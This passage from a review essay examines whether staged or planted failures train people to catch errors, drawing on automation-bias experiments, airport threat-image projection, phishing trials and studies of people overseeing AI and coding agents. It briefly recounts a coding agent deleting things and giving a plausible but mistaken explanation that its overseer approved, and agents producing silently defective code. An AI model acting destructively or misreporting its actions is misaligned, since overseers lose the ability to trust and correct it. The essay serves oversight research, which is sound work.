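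By the second miss, the warned students had caught up. They had apparently learned from a single failure during the test what the others had learned in training. Researchers call the unusually poor response to an automated system's first failure the *first-failure effect*, and much of the value of staged failures may come from letting people experience that first failure where it does no harm. Overseers can learn on the job if their first real failure means ten minutes of rework, so rehearsal is more useful when a failure could do serious damage, such as deleting a database.

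The last two rows show no benefit. Both groups had received only correct diagnoses during training, and both accepted the wrong diagnosis at about the same high rate. The six or so students who rejected it had opened 89% of the relevant readings over the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. They were already in the habit of checking diagnoses, and practice with misses did not give the others that habit.

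### Why one kind of failure does not prepare people for another

In the two Berlin experiments, training made people check only for the kind of failure they had seen. People who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses but didn't check for faults when the automation raised no alarm, and the reverse was true for people who had seen it miss faults.

One explanation, from research on warning systems, is that acting on an alarm and relaxing when there is none are separate responses, and people can adjust one without the other. A student who has seen the aid miss two faults has learned not to rely on it to report every fault, but has no new reason to question its diagnoses, because every one the student received was correct. On this account, the students concentrated their effort where the aid had failed before and weren't careless in general.

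Bahner and colleagues regard this precision as mostly desirable, because people who can tell an aid's reliable functions from its unreliable ones don't need to distrust all of it. But they also point out that an older study by Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function spread to others. Perhaps people judge two functions separately only when they look clearly different, as an alarm and a diagnosis do. A coding agent reports its plans, results and mistakes in the same style of prose, and these experiments don't show whether overseers would treat those as one function or several.

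A separate experiment tested all the training conditions together and after a longer delay. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a process-control simulation with an aid that was either fully reliable, prone to missing faults, or prone to misdiagnosing them. A week later, they worked for three hours and encountered both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with misses were very likely to follow the aid when it misdiagnosed a fault. Across the experiment, misdiagnoses led to many more errors than misses did.

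Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, found a similar imbalance in people who had not trained on failures. After the aid had been right on several problems, it suddenly gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. Missing advice slowed people down and made them somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People who get no advice know they still have to solve the problem, which is less obvious when wrong advice seems to have solved it.

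If a company can stage only one kind of agent failure, a plausible but mistaken explanation is probably better than a failure the agent doesn't mention. Staging both would be better still, since people who practise on one seem to remain vulnerable to the other.

Grigorev's experience that evening fits this pattern, though it is a single case. He had just caught the agent building too much, but that gave him no particular reason to doubt its explanation for deleting things.

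### How long one failure stays with people

Manzey and colleagues tested whether the effect of a failure lasts by giving 88 engineering students the version of the aid that carries out repairs itself. The aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session for half of the students and began with correct diagnoses for the other half. After either five or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave every student a wrong one.

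All of the students knew how to check the aid's diagnoses. *Misuse of automation*, a conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the same experiment, reports that the researchers admitted only people who had passed a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults without the aid. They also told the students that the aid was reliable but imperfect, and that they should always verify its diagnoses.

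| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | It was the first failure they had met | It was the second |
|---|---|---|
| After five correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The main result, in the bottom row, favours experience over a warning, with one earlier failure cutting the error rate by about three-quarters. But the rows above show that nearly all of this advantage came from students who met the second failure soon after the first. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups did about equally well. There were only 11 errors in the whole experiment, too few to tell whether the protection lasts or is mostly gone within two hours.

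Click records suggest that the extra checking lasts. Over 20 correct diagnoses, students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not narrow significantly during the session. But the two groups made two and three errors respectively on the final failure, so in this small sample the extra checking made almost no difference to how many students caught it.

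Trust and behaviour changed differently. Manzey and colleagues describe two feedback loops. Each correct diagnosis raises trust a little, which tempts people to check less, and because the aid is usually right, checking less rarely causes problems. A failure lowers trust by much more than a correct diagnosis raises it. In their experiment, trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking stayed high throughout. In the experiment with the one-week delay, differences in trust between the training groups also disappeared during the test. A manager who surveyed overseers about their trust in an agent could therefore conclude that a drill had worn off while people were still checking as carefully as before, or fail to notice when they stopped doing so.

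Students who had experienced an early failure also didn't seem to become distrustful of every diagnosis. They took about as long as the others to accept or reject one but looked at more of the evidence first, which is consistent with being better at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones. However, the error figures cover only the final wrong diagnosis, so they don't show whether these students also rejected more correct diagnoses.

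If first experiences with a system matter most, the best time to stage a failure may be before an overseer gets used to the agent being right. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) offers some support for this from more recent research, noting that early interactions with a system strongly shape how people use it later.

### Looking without seeing

People can open the right reading without taking it in. In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, an automated aid gave its first wrong diagnosis after a series of correct ones, and 18 participants followed it. Eleven of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The fault was not especially hard to diagnose, since 93% of a comparison group diagnosed it correctly without an aid.

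Participants who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had before, as if they had noticed that something did not fit. Those who followed the diagnosis went through the contradictory readings at their usual pace.

In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the final decision and asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of them could not report the readings correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The fifth noticed the contradiction but approved the repair anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

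Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. It makes measuring oversight from logs risky, since an overseer can open every changed file out of habit without reading any of them. Training could encourage this habit if it rewards people for completing a checklist. Occasionally pausing an exercise to ask what a file contained would show who had read it.

In the earlier experiment, participants opened more than 90% of the necessary readings on average, and nearly all of them for simple faults. They more often skipped the slower checks needed to verify a diagnosis of the most complex faults, which involved changing a setting and watching how the system responded. Participants whose aid carried out repairs for them skipped these checks most often. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar effect in an experiment with a newer AI tool. The 2,784 participants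 labelled data with suggestions from an AI system, and they corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work.

For someone overseeing a coding agent, the equivalent of a time-consuming check might be running a command on a copy of the database first. A drill may persuade people that such a check is worthwhile, but making the check quicker would probably help them keep doing it.

### Drivers of automated cars

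Researchers have studied similar questions in automated driving, where the response is simpler because the driver only has to brake or steer. Some cars can drive themselves under certain conditions and prompt the driver to take over when those conditions end. Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems (2017) tested whether drivers in a simulator respond better to this prompt if they have been prepared for it. One group had no preparation, one read a description, one practised a takeover, and one did both.

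Preparation helped drivers more in the first takeover than in the next one. This matches the Berlin result, in which students overlooked the aid's first miss but caught its second. Drivers with no preparation also trusted the car most, both before and after using it. But the car announced that it needed help, so the experiment, like the predictable airline drills, tested how people respond to a failure and not whether they recognize one.

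Victor and colleagues (2018) studied the harder case, in which the car gives no warning. On a test track, drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a large rubbish bag. The automated car would not brake for either. In the experiments where drivers had to respond on their own, 21 of 76 crashed into the obstacle while looking at it.

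The car had reminded these drivers to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits and told them they were responsible for intervening. They saw the obstacle but apparently expected the car to deal with it. A driver with both hands on the wheel can act immediately, unlike Yue with her phone, but first has to conclude that the car won't act.

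The test-track study shows that instructions and attention are sometimes not enough. It did not compare drivers who had practised this failure with drivers who hadn't, so it does not show whether practice would have helped. The Berlin results make it plausible that one surprise of this kind would change how people react to the next. They also suggest that drivers who have practised braking for a stationary car might still trust the automation when it drifts out of its lane.

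### From one afternoon to months of approvals

The Berlin participants were engineering students paid to work in a simulation, where a wrong decision endangered nobody. Most of the training experiments had only a few dozen participants, and most came from a single laboratory using versions of one task, so the size of any one effect is uncertain. The finding that protection is specific to the type of failure is better supported, because it appeared with both kinds of training in Berlin and again in the experiment with 45 people.

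The task was also easier to check than an agent's work. When the aid was wrong, the readings clearly contradicted it, and the students had spent hours learning which readings to consult. Overseers of agents often have no set list of things to check. Someone who can't tell a sound database command from a destructive one would gain little from a staged failure that only taught them to look harder, and would need to learn that skill first.

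Failures were also far more frequent than they are at work. In the companion experiment, a fault occurred about every seven minutes, and the aid mishandled three of the 14 faults. Faults this frequent gave participants good reason to stay alert. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that participants had only a few hours to develop habits that form over months or years in a real job.

That makes the time between training and a real failure the largest gap in this evidence. The longest delay in these training experiments was one week, and participants did not use a consistently correct aid during that week. The longest run of correct advice between two failures was 20 diagnoses. An overseer who answers 40 permission requests a day would pass that number in about half a day.

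## Planted threats in real work: airport screening and simulated phishing

A failure staged once in training may lose its effect after months in which the agent works correctly. Employers can renew the experience with *planted failures*, which are known errors or threats inserted into real work to see whether people catch them. Airports add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Both practices measure performance, but they are worth copying as training only if they make people better at catching real threats.

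### Why people miss rare targets

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Targets can be even rarer in real work, such as breast screening in North America, which finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

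Trained staff show the effect too. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Wolfe's team in which airport security officers showed much the same pattern as novices. They also cite similar studies of radiologists.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, mainly because they become readier to answer "nothing there". They usually raise fewer false alarms as well. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the threshold for reporting a target rose by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14) when targets were rare. The ability to tell targets from clutter differed by only 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37), which is consistent with no change. The true shift in threshold is probably smaller than 1.80, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

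People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. Eye-tracking studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that they look at fewer objects per image. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) attributes most misses to lapses of attention. If that is right, an overseer could know what a destructive command looks like and still approve one.

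### Making targets frequent again

Wolfe's team tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including a second searcher and a forced delay before answering. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people were told after each answer whether it was right. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues report that people's lower threshold for calling something a target lasted into the next period of rare targets, and that bursts had this effect on airport security officers too.

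Feedback doesn't always help. Across the pooled studies, the threshold rose more when people got feedback after every answer. Feedback seems to work by teaching people how common targets are. They learn to expect many targets during a burst, but during an ordinary search, where targets are rare, feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so they expect even fewer.

An overseer whose agent is nearly always right gets the second kind of feedback all day.

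### Weapons that aren't there

Many countries require airports to use *threat image projection*, which resembles Wolfe's bursts but spreads the targets through the working day. The software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a real bag. When the screener reports the threat, a message immediately identifies it as a projection. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

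The public evidence that the system improves detection is thin. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted the system, compared with those that had not. Screeners also said the system made the job more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may have made other changes at the same time. The performance data are also classified, so outsiders can't check how large the benefit is or whether it extends to real weapons.

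The planted images can also be recognisable as fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some contain visual artefacts or show implausible scenes. A screener could learn to spot the artefacts instead of the weapons.

Becker and colleagues tested the principle on students who searched for a letter T among shapes like an L. Only 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either in one burst or scattered among the 250 ordinary ones, and both methods helped students find more of the targets in the ordinary trials. In a later experiment with 32 students and two possible targets, scattered feedback trials raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%.

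The benefit was narrow, however. When students searched for either a T or an O and every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in the later experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers planted most often, which may explain the result. Operators in the Berlin experiments similarly checked only for the kind of failure they had met in training.

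The benefit persisted without the feedback, so it apparently came mostly from how often the planted targets appeared. The method therefore requires many planted targets. In the first experiment, the scattered trials raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. If 1,000 agent runs included ten failures, a company would have to plant about 320 more failed runs to reach 25%. Nobody knows how much benefit a realistic number would bring.

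It is also unclear whether planting makes people better at telling real targets from harmless items. False alarms did not rise in Becker's experiments, but they were so rare that a change would have been hard to see. They did rise with Wolfe's bursts. If rarity mainly makes people less willing to raise an alarm, planted targets may mainly make them more willing again. Overseers would then catch more failures by stopping the agent more often, whether or not it was failing. An employer would also have to compare planting with the alternatives. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people check each image.

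### Fake emails in three workplaces

The field evidence on phishing is much better. In *embedded training*, a company sends its staff a fake phishing email and shows advice to anyone who falls for it. People get the advice just after their mistake, when they should be most willing to learn, and early laboratory studies found that the training worked. Researchers have since run large randomised trials among people doing their ordinary jobs.

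*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Over 15 months, the company sent each of them eight fake emails. Employees counted as falling for an email if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. In half of the group, those who fell for one then saw a page that explained the mistake and offered a video and quizzes, while the other half saw no such page.

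In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an error message. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a static page of advice or an interactive set of questions, which was either general or adapted to the email.

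*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) compared three groups of employees at an American financial technology firm. About 6,000 watched mandatory video lectures, another 6,000 also did interactive exercises with sample emails, and 462 had no training until after the study. After the training, each person in all three groups received one fake phishing email. The trial therefore tested the effect of teaching people about phishing, and used the fake email only to measure that effect.

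| Trial | Outcome | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues, 15 months | Fake emails that led to a dangerous action | about 3.7% | about 4.6% |
| Ho and colleagues, eight months | Clicks, averaged over ten different emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Rozema and Davis, one email | Clicks | 9.8% | 10.5% |

In the 15-month trial, the training backfired. The trained half performed 2,730 dangerous actions and the untrained half 2,155, and 801 trained employees clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 untrained ones. A false sense of security may explain this. Among survey respondents who remembered the page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, perhaps because they thought the company had caught a real attack. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is a guess.

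In the hospital trial, training had a small but real benefit, lowering the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points (the table's rounding makes the difference look slightly larger). The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of staff clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of all staff had clicked at least once. Staff also had to take a general security course every year, but those who had just taken it did no better than those who had taken it many months earlier.

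The financial firm's control group had only 462 people, so chance alone could easily move the untrained click rate by two or three points, and the trial could have missed a benefit as small as the hospital's. The results still make a large benefit unlikely. Training may have helped with the hardest emails, and trained staff seemed to click more on easy ones, but few untrained people received each type.

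Putting warnings on emails was simpler than training and worked much better. In the 15-month trial, the company added a warning to the top of some of its fake emails saying that the message looked suspicious. Employees who saw short warnings performed 998 dangerous actions, compared with 2,994 in an equally large group that saw no warnings. This probably overstates the benefit, because a real filter would also flag legitimate emails that looked suspicious, and the company did not put the new warnings on those.

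### The case for training that people finish

Companies that sell training report much larger gains. KnowBe4 (2025), one of the largest, advertises an 86% fall in click rates. In a separate paper, KnowBe4 reports a 96% improvement among users who had training at least monthly and fake emails at least weekly. But organisations that choose to test every week may differ from the rest in other ways, and a company can lower its click rate by sending easier emails. The hospital trial avoided the second problem by sending trained and untrained staff the same messages in the same months.

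A better defence is that most people in these trials hardly trained. At the hospital, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Staff who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who were offered one but didn't finish it.

People who finish a security exercise may have been more careful all along, so Ho and colleagues made the same comparison among staff who had received static pages. If careful people were more likely to finish, finishers should have done better there too. They did not, which the researchers see as some evidence that the interactive content itself helped.

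This check is fairly weak because finishing meant different things in the two groups. Someone with a static page could finish by scrolling down and pressing a button, while someone with an interactive session had to answer every question. The interactive sessions may therefore have separated careful people from careless ones more effectively. Comparing everyone who was offered each type avoids this problem, and their average click rates were almost identical, at 12.0% for interactive training and 12.1% for static pages. But so few people finished that even a real 19% benefit would have changed the average by at most half a percentage point.

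The financial firm's trial is a more useful test because its interactive exercises were mandatory and 89% of the people assigned to each type of training completed it. Of those who did the exercises, 10.4% clicked, compared with 10.6% of those who only watched the lectures. A 19% reduction would have lowered the rate to about 8.6%, and with 6,000 people in each group, the trial would very probably have detected it. The firm's exercises differed from the hospital's and came before employees had made a mistake, so they may have been less effective. Still, self-selection now looks like the better explanation for most of the hospital result.

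### Reporting instead of clicking

Defenders of training also argue that reporting may matter more than clicking. Attackers often send the same email to many people, so one early report lets the company remove the email before others open it. In the 15-month trial, about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attack reached 100 employees, someone would very probably report it within five minutes.

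That makes a report button valuable, but it doesn't show that training gets more people to press it. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting. CERIAS (2026), a security research centre at Purdue University, describes an analysis of about 4,000 employees at a financial technology firm, where people with interactive training reported 37% more often than untrained ones. This seems to be an earlier analysis of the study by Rozema and Davis, who are also at Purdue. In their full results, 9.9% of the interactive group and 8.9% of the untrained group reported the email, a difference that was not statistically significant. Feedback looks more promising. In the 15-month trial, employees who learned that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more, although people already inclined to report also had more chances to receive that feedback.

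Reports about agents would help in a similar way if many people in a company used the same faulty agent, but they would not help the overseer who encountered the fault first, whose database might already have been deleted.

### Why screeners may benefit more than office staff

A screener's main task is to detect threats, and a planted threat is a prompt to do it better. Screeners must make a decision about every bag, and regulations require training both at the start and throughout their careers, as *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* explains. A nurse who opens a simulated phishing email about vacation policy is trying to learn about vacation, so checking for threats is a second task added to a busy day.

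A later trial suggests that this second task depends more on attention than on knowledge. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company over about six weeks. Some of those who fell for an email saw a training page. Others received only a message the next morning, telling them they had failed a test and would have to take training if they failed again. The control group received no feedback.

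| Among employees who fell for at least one email | No response | Training page | Warning message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell for two | 23.6% | 21.2% | 14.0% |
| Fell for all three | 7.9% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The warning worked at least as well as the page, although it taught nothing about how to recognise phishing. In interviews, even employees who had failed repeatedly said they found little new or useful in the training material. The researchers conclude that people benefit from the reminder. Fear may also have helped, since the company sent a copy of the warning to each employee's manager. Offering chocolates for correct reports did not help.

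If phishing exercises help mainly by reminding people, their frequency matters. Lain and colleagues cite an estimate that the effect of an exercise lasts 10 to 30 days. Their own emails came a few weeks apart. The hospital's came about once a month and those in the 15-month trial about once every two months, so much of the effect could have faded before the next test. In Becker's first experiment, by contrast, one trial in six was planted.

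Feedback also differs, because screeners are told immediately when they catch a planted weapon, while staff who ignore a fake phishing email usually hear nothing. In a typical hospital exercise, about 90% of staff ignored the email, and many of them failed a later test. Only those who clicked were shown the lesson, and most of them closed it.

These differences make it plausible that planted threats work better in airports, but threat image projection has had no public trial comparable to the workplace trials of embedded phishing training. Phishing training also looked good in the laboratory, before those trials found little benefit or even harm. The benefit of threat image projection might also shrink in such a trial.

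An overseer whose whole job is to monitor agents' runs resembles a screener. A developer who approves commands while building something else resembles the nurse, as did Grigorev, who was trying to move a website. An occasional fake request followed by a page of advice would probably change little for such developers. Frequent planted requests, with an immediate message after each decision, are more likely to help. They could also backfire, as the phishing page may have, if a developer who has just approved a fake deletion concludes that the company will always stop a real one.

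## People who are shown or taught the errors of AI systems

Researchers have only recently begun to test how well people catch the mistakes of AI agents. In their experiments, people watch an AI system make mistakes, learn which kinds of task it tends to get wrong, or practise intervening when a running agent fails. These activities are easy to confuse, but only the last is simulated failure training, and researchers have studied it least.

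### Watching an AI make mistakes

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool trying to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either all among the simplest diagrams or all among the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents for each diagram it got right. Whether a bid succeeded depended on a random price, which gave participants a reason to bid what the chance was worth to them.

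The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. This matched the researchers' main preregistered prediction. They had also predicted that errors on easy diagrams would lower bids more, because such errors make a tool seem unpredictable. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

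People bid less for worse tools, but not by much. If they had expected each tool to succeed as often as it did in the demonstration, the chance would have been worth about 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the tool. That value fell by 20 cents from the best tool to the worst, while bids fell by only six cents. The comparison is rough because bids also depended on how well people thought they could write the instructions.

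We can't tell from a lower bid whether someone would notice a wrong diagram, because participants never had to find an error. The researchers summarised the tool's failures for them before the bidding. An overseer who lost confidence in a coding agent might give it fewer tasks but approve the remaining work as carelessly as before. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which warning people about AI as a source lowered their general trust in it, but AI-generated misinformation influenced their reasoning as much as before.

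Experience with real agents may have mixed effects. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate short descriptions of agent failures. People who had experienced a type of failure rated it easier to notice than people who thought it plausible but had never encountered it. They also rated it less serious and were more willing to delegate again. The failures participants rated most serious tended to be those they rated hardest to notice.

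These are opinions about written scenarios, and people can only report the failures they noticed, like the pilots interviewed about disorientation. So the higher noticeability ratings don't show that experience improves detection.

### Learning where an AI tends to fail

Researchers have tried for several years to teach people an AI system's weak points before they use it, sometimes called onboarding. In exemplar-based teaching, people work through selected cases and apply what they learn about the AI's successes and failures to new cases. Later methods describe the weak points in words. In 2023 Hussein Mozannar and colleagues used an algorithm to group similar cases in which people and an AI performed differently, then used a language model to describe each group. People who studied the descriptions classified images more accurately with an AI's help, but did no better on exam questions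 with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model.

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why attempts to teach people the errors of language models had failed. One possibility was that the errors had no pattern to teach. To check, the researchers grouped test questions by subject or skill and calculated two figures for each group. *Coverage* is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group, and the *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. They considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least a third of its answers were wrong.

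On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. A better model may therefore leave less to teach, because more of its errors are scattered among tasks it usually gets right.

Another possibility was that the 2023 method had given people in the earlier study inaccurate descriptions of the patterns. Stringham and colleagues had a language model rate how closely automatically generated descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The 2023 method averaged 3.25 at best. A simpler method, which gave a language model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, often came close to 4.

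Stringham and colleagues also questioned the earlier study's measure of success, which was the accuracy of people working with the AI. Someone who learns that a model is bad at statistics might correctly distrust its answer but still get the question wrong because they don't know any statistics. Their accuracy wouldn't show what they had learned, so the researchers measured whether people could predict when the model would fail.

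The researchers recruited 20 people, mostly through their own network of doctoral students and friends. Each person said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. Results by subject varied widely.

| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before teaching | After teaching |
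|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions that fitted none of the descriptions | 0% | 63% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Predictions got worse in the last four subjects, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't clearly fit the question. Each subject had few questions, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the drops in machine learning and moral scenarios are large enough to take seriously. A person who has learned that an agent makes mistakes with databases still has to recognise which commands affect a database.

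The overall gain is also less certain than it looks, because the study had no untaught group and participants saw the same questions twice. They improved even on questions that fitted none of the descriptions, perhaps because they assumed the AI could handle anything the descriptions didn't mention. That assumption would be dangerous for an overseer, since a list of known failures is never complete.

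The task was to predict failure from the question alone. That skill could help someone decide what to delegate or which runs to watch closely. But an overseer must also judge individual pieces of work, and an agent can fail on a task it nearly always gets right.

### Checking what an agent did

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested how well people find mistakes in an agent's work. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visits. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

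In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was using an unofficial website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

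The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short account with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the short account and 65% with the checklist. Each format was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which is much the same reason Grigorev approved the destroy command.

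The third study combined the checklist and assumptions with links to the relevant evidence and compared this interface with the ordinary display. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each.

| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
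| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose slightly because participants stopped rejecting right answers with the new display, which they had done twice with the old one. The detailed results imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. With the new display they found errors sooner, but they were also more confident when they missed one, possibly because it showed green check marks beside requirements that the agent had classified as met. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have failed to detect a moderate improvement in error-finding.

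The same problem can occur even when the overall score improves. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. A display that broke the advice down and explained it raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately from 61.8% to 66.9%. They followed right advice more often (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). The overall score rose because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, but they were no better at telling when it was wrong.

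Prompting people to question an AI's plan also has uneven results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that people asked to consider the plan's assumptions missed fewer errors than people asked "what if" questions. No other difference in missed errors between the groups was statistically significant.

None of these studies trained anyone on failures. They show that giving overseers more information can make them faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors, so training might still help.

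### A coding agent with hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing practice. The researchers asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks. For two others, its code had a visible defect that made the automated checks fail. For the last two, its code had a silent defect and passed the checks. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

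Participants did three tasks, one of each type, and then saw how their solutions had performed. Many learned only then that code they had approved was wrong. They then did three more tasks. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second.

| What participants did when a defect was silent | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required ones | 91.7% | 91.4% |
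| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed it | 27.8% | 51.4% |

Nearly everyone was already checking in the first round, so the improvement seems to have come from better checks and better interpretation of the results. In one task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Some people ran a test that exposed the problem but still didn't notice it, like the Berlin students who opened the right readings without taking them in. Only the increases in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between tasks.

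The result is encouraging, but no group did the second round without seeing its earlier results, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the tasks and the software. One participant said that failing a task made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". That is a good reason to search harder in an experiment, but the effect may not last through a month of ordinary work. The number of defects fixed also doesn't measure whether people became needlessly suspicious of sound code. And the second round took place in the same session with the same agent, so it provides little evidence about whether the gain would carry over to later sessions or other agents.

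Visible failures were less useful. Overall, participants caught about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible one. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more careful but that the effect faded after a single success. Only six people had the correct task in between, so the difference could be mostly chance.

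If the fading is real, it contrasts with the Berlin experiments, in which students who had met one wrong diagnosis kept checking through 20 correct ones. The type of failure may explain the difference. The Berlin students learned that the aid could be wrong without warning. A visible failure in the coding tasks showed people that the automated checks could catch a mistake, which may even have made them trust a pass more. The results shown between rounds, however, made it clear that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

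People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a silent defect. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, and seeing their first-round results didn't significantly change this. More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects (16.7% for beginners, 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced programmers), but people with more experience of using agents did no better than others. Everyday use apparently doesn't teach people to catch silent defects, perhaps because they seldom find out which ones they missed.

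### The experiment that is missing

Two university projects have come closer to teaching through practice, but neither tested whether the learning carried over to other agents. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that 917 students did in an introductory C programming course. Students asked an AI to write code for an assigned problem. If the code was correct, the software had the AI add a small bug, such as counting each item twice, and confirmed that the altered code ran but failed the tests. The students then had to fix the code.

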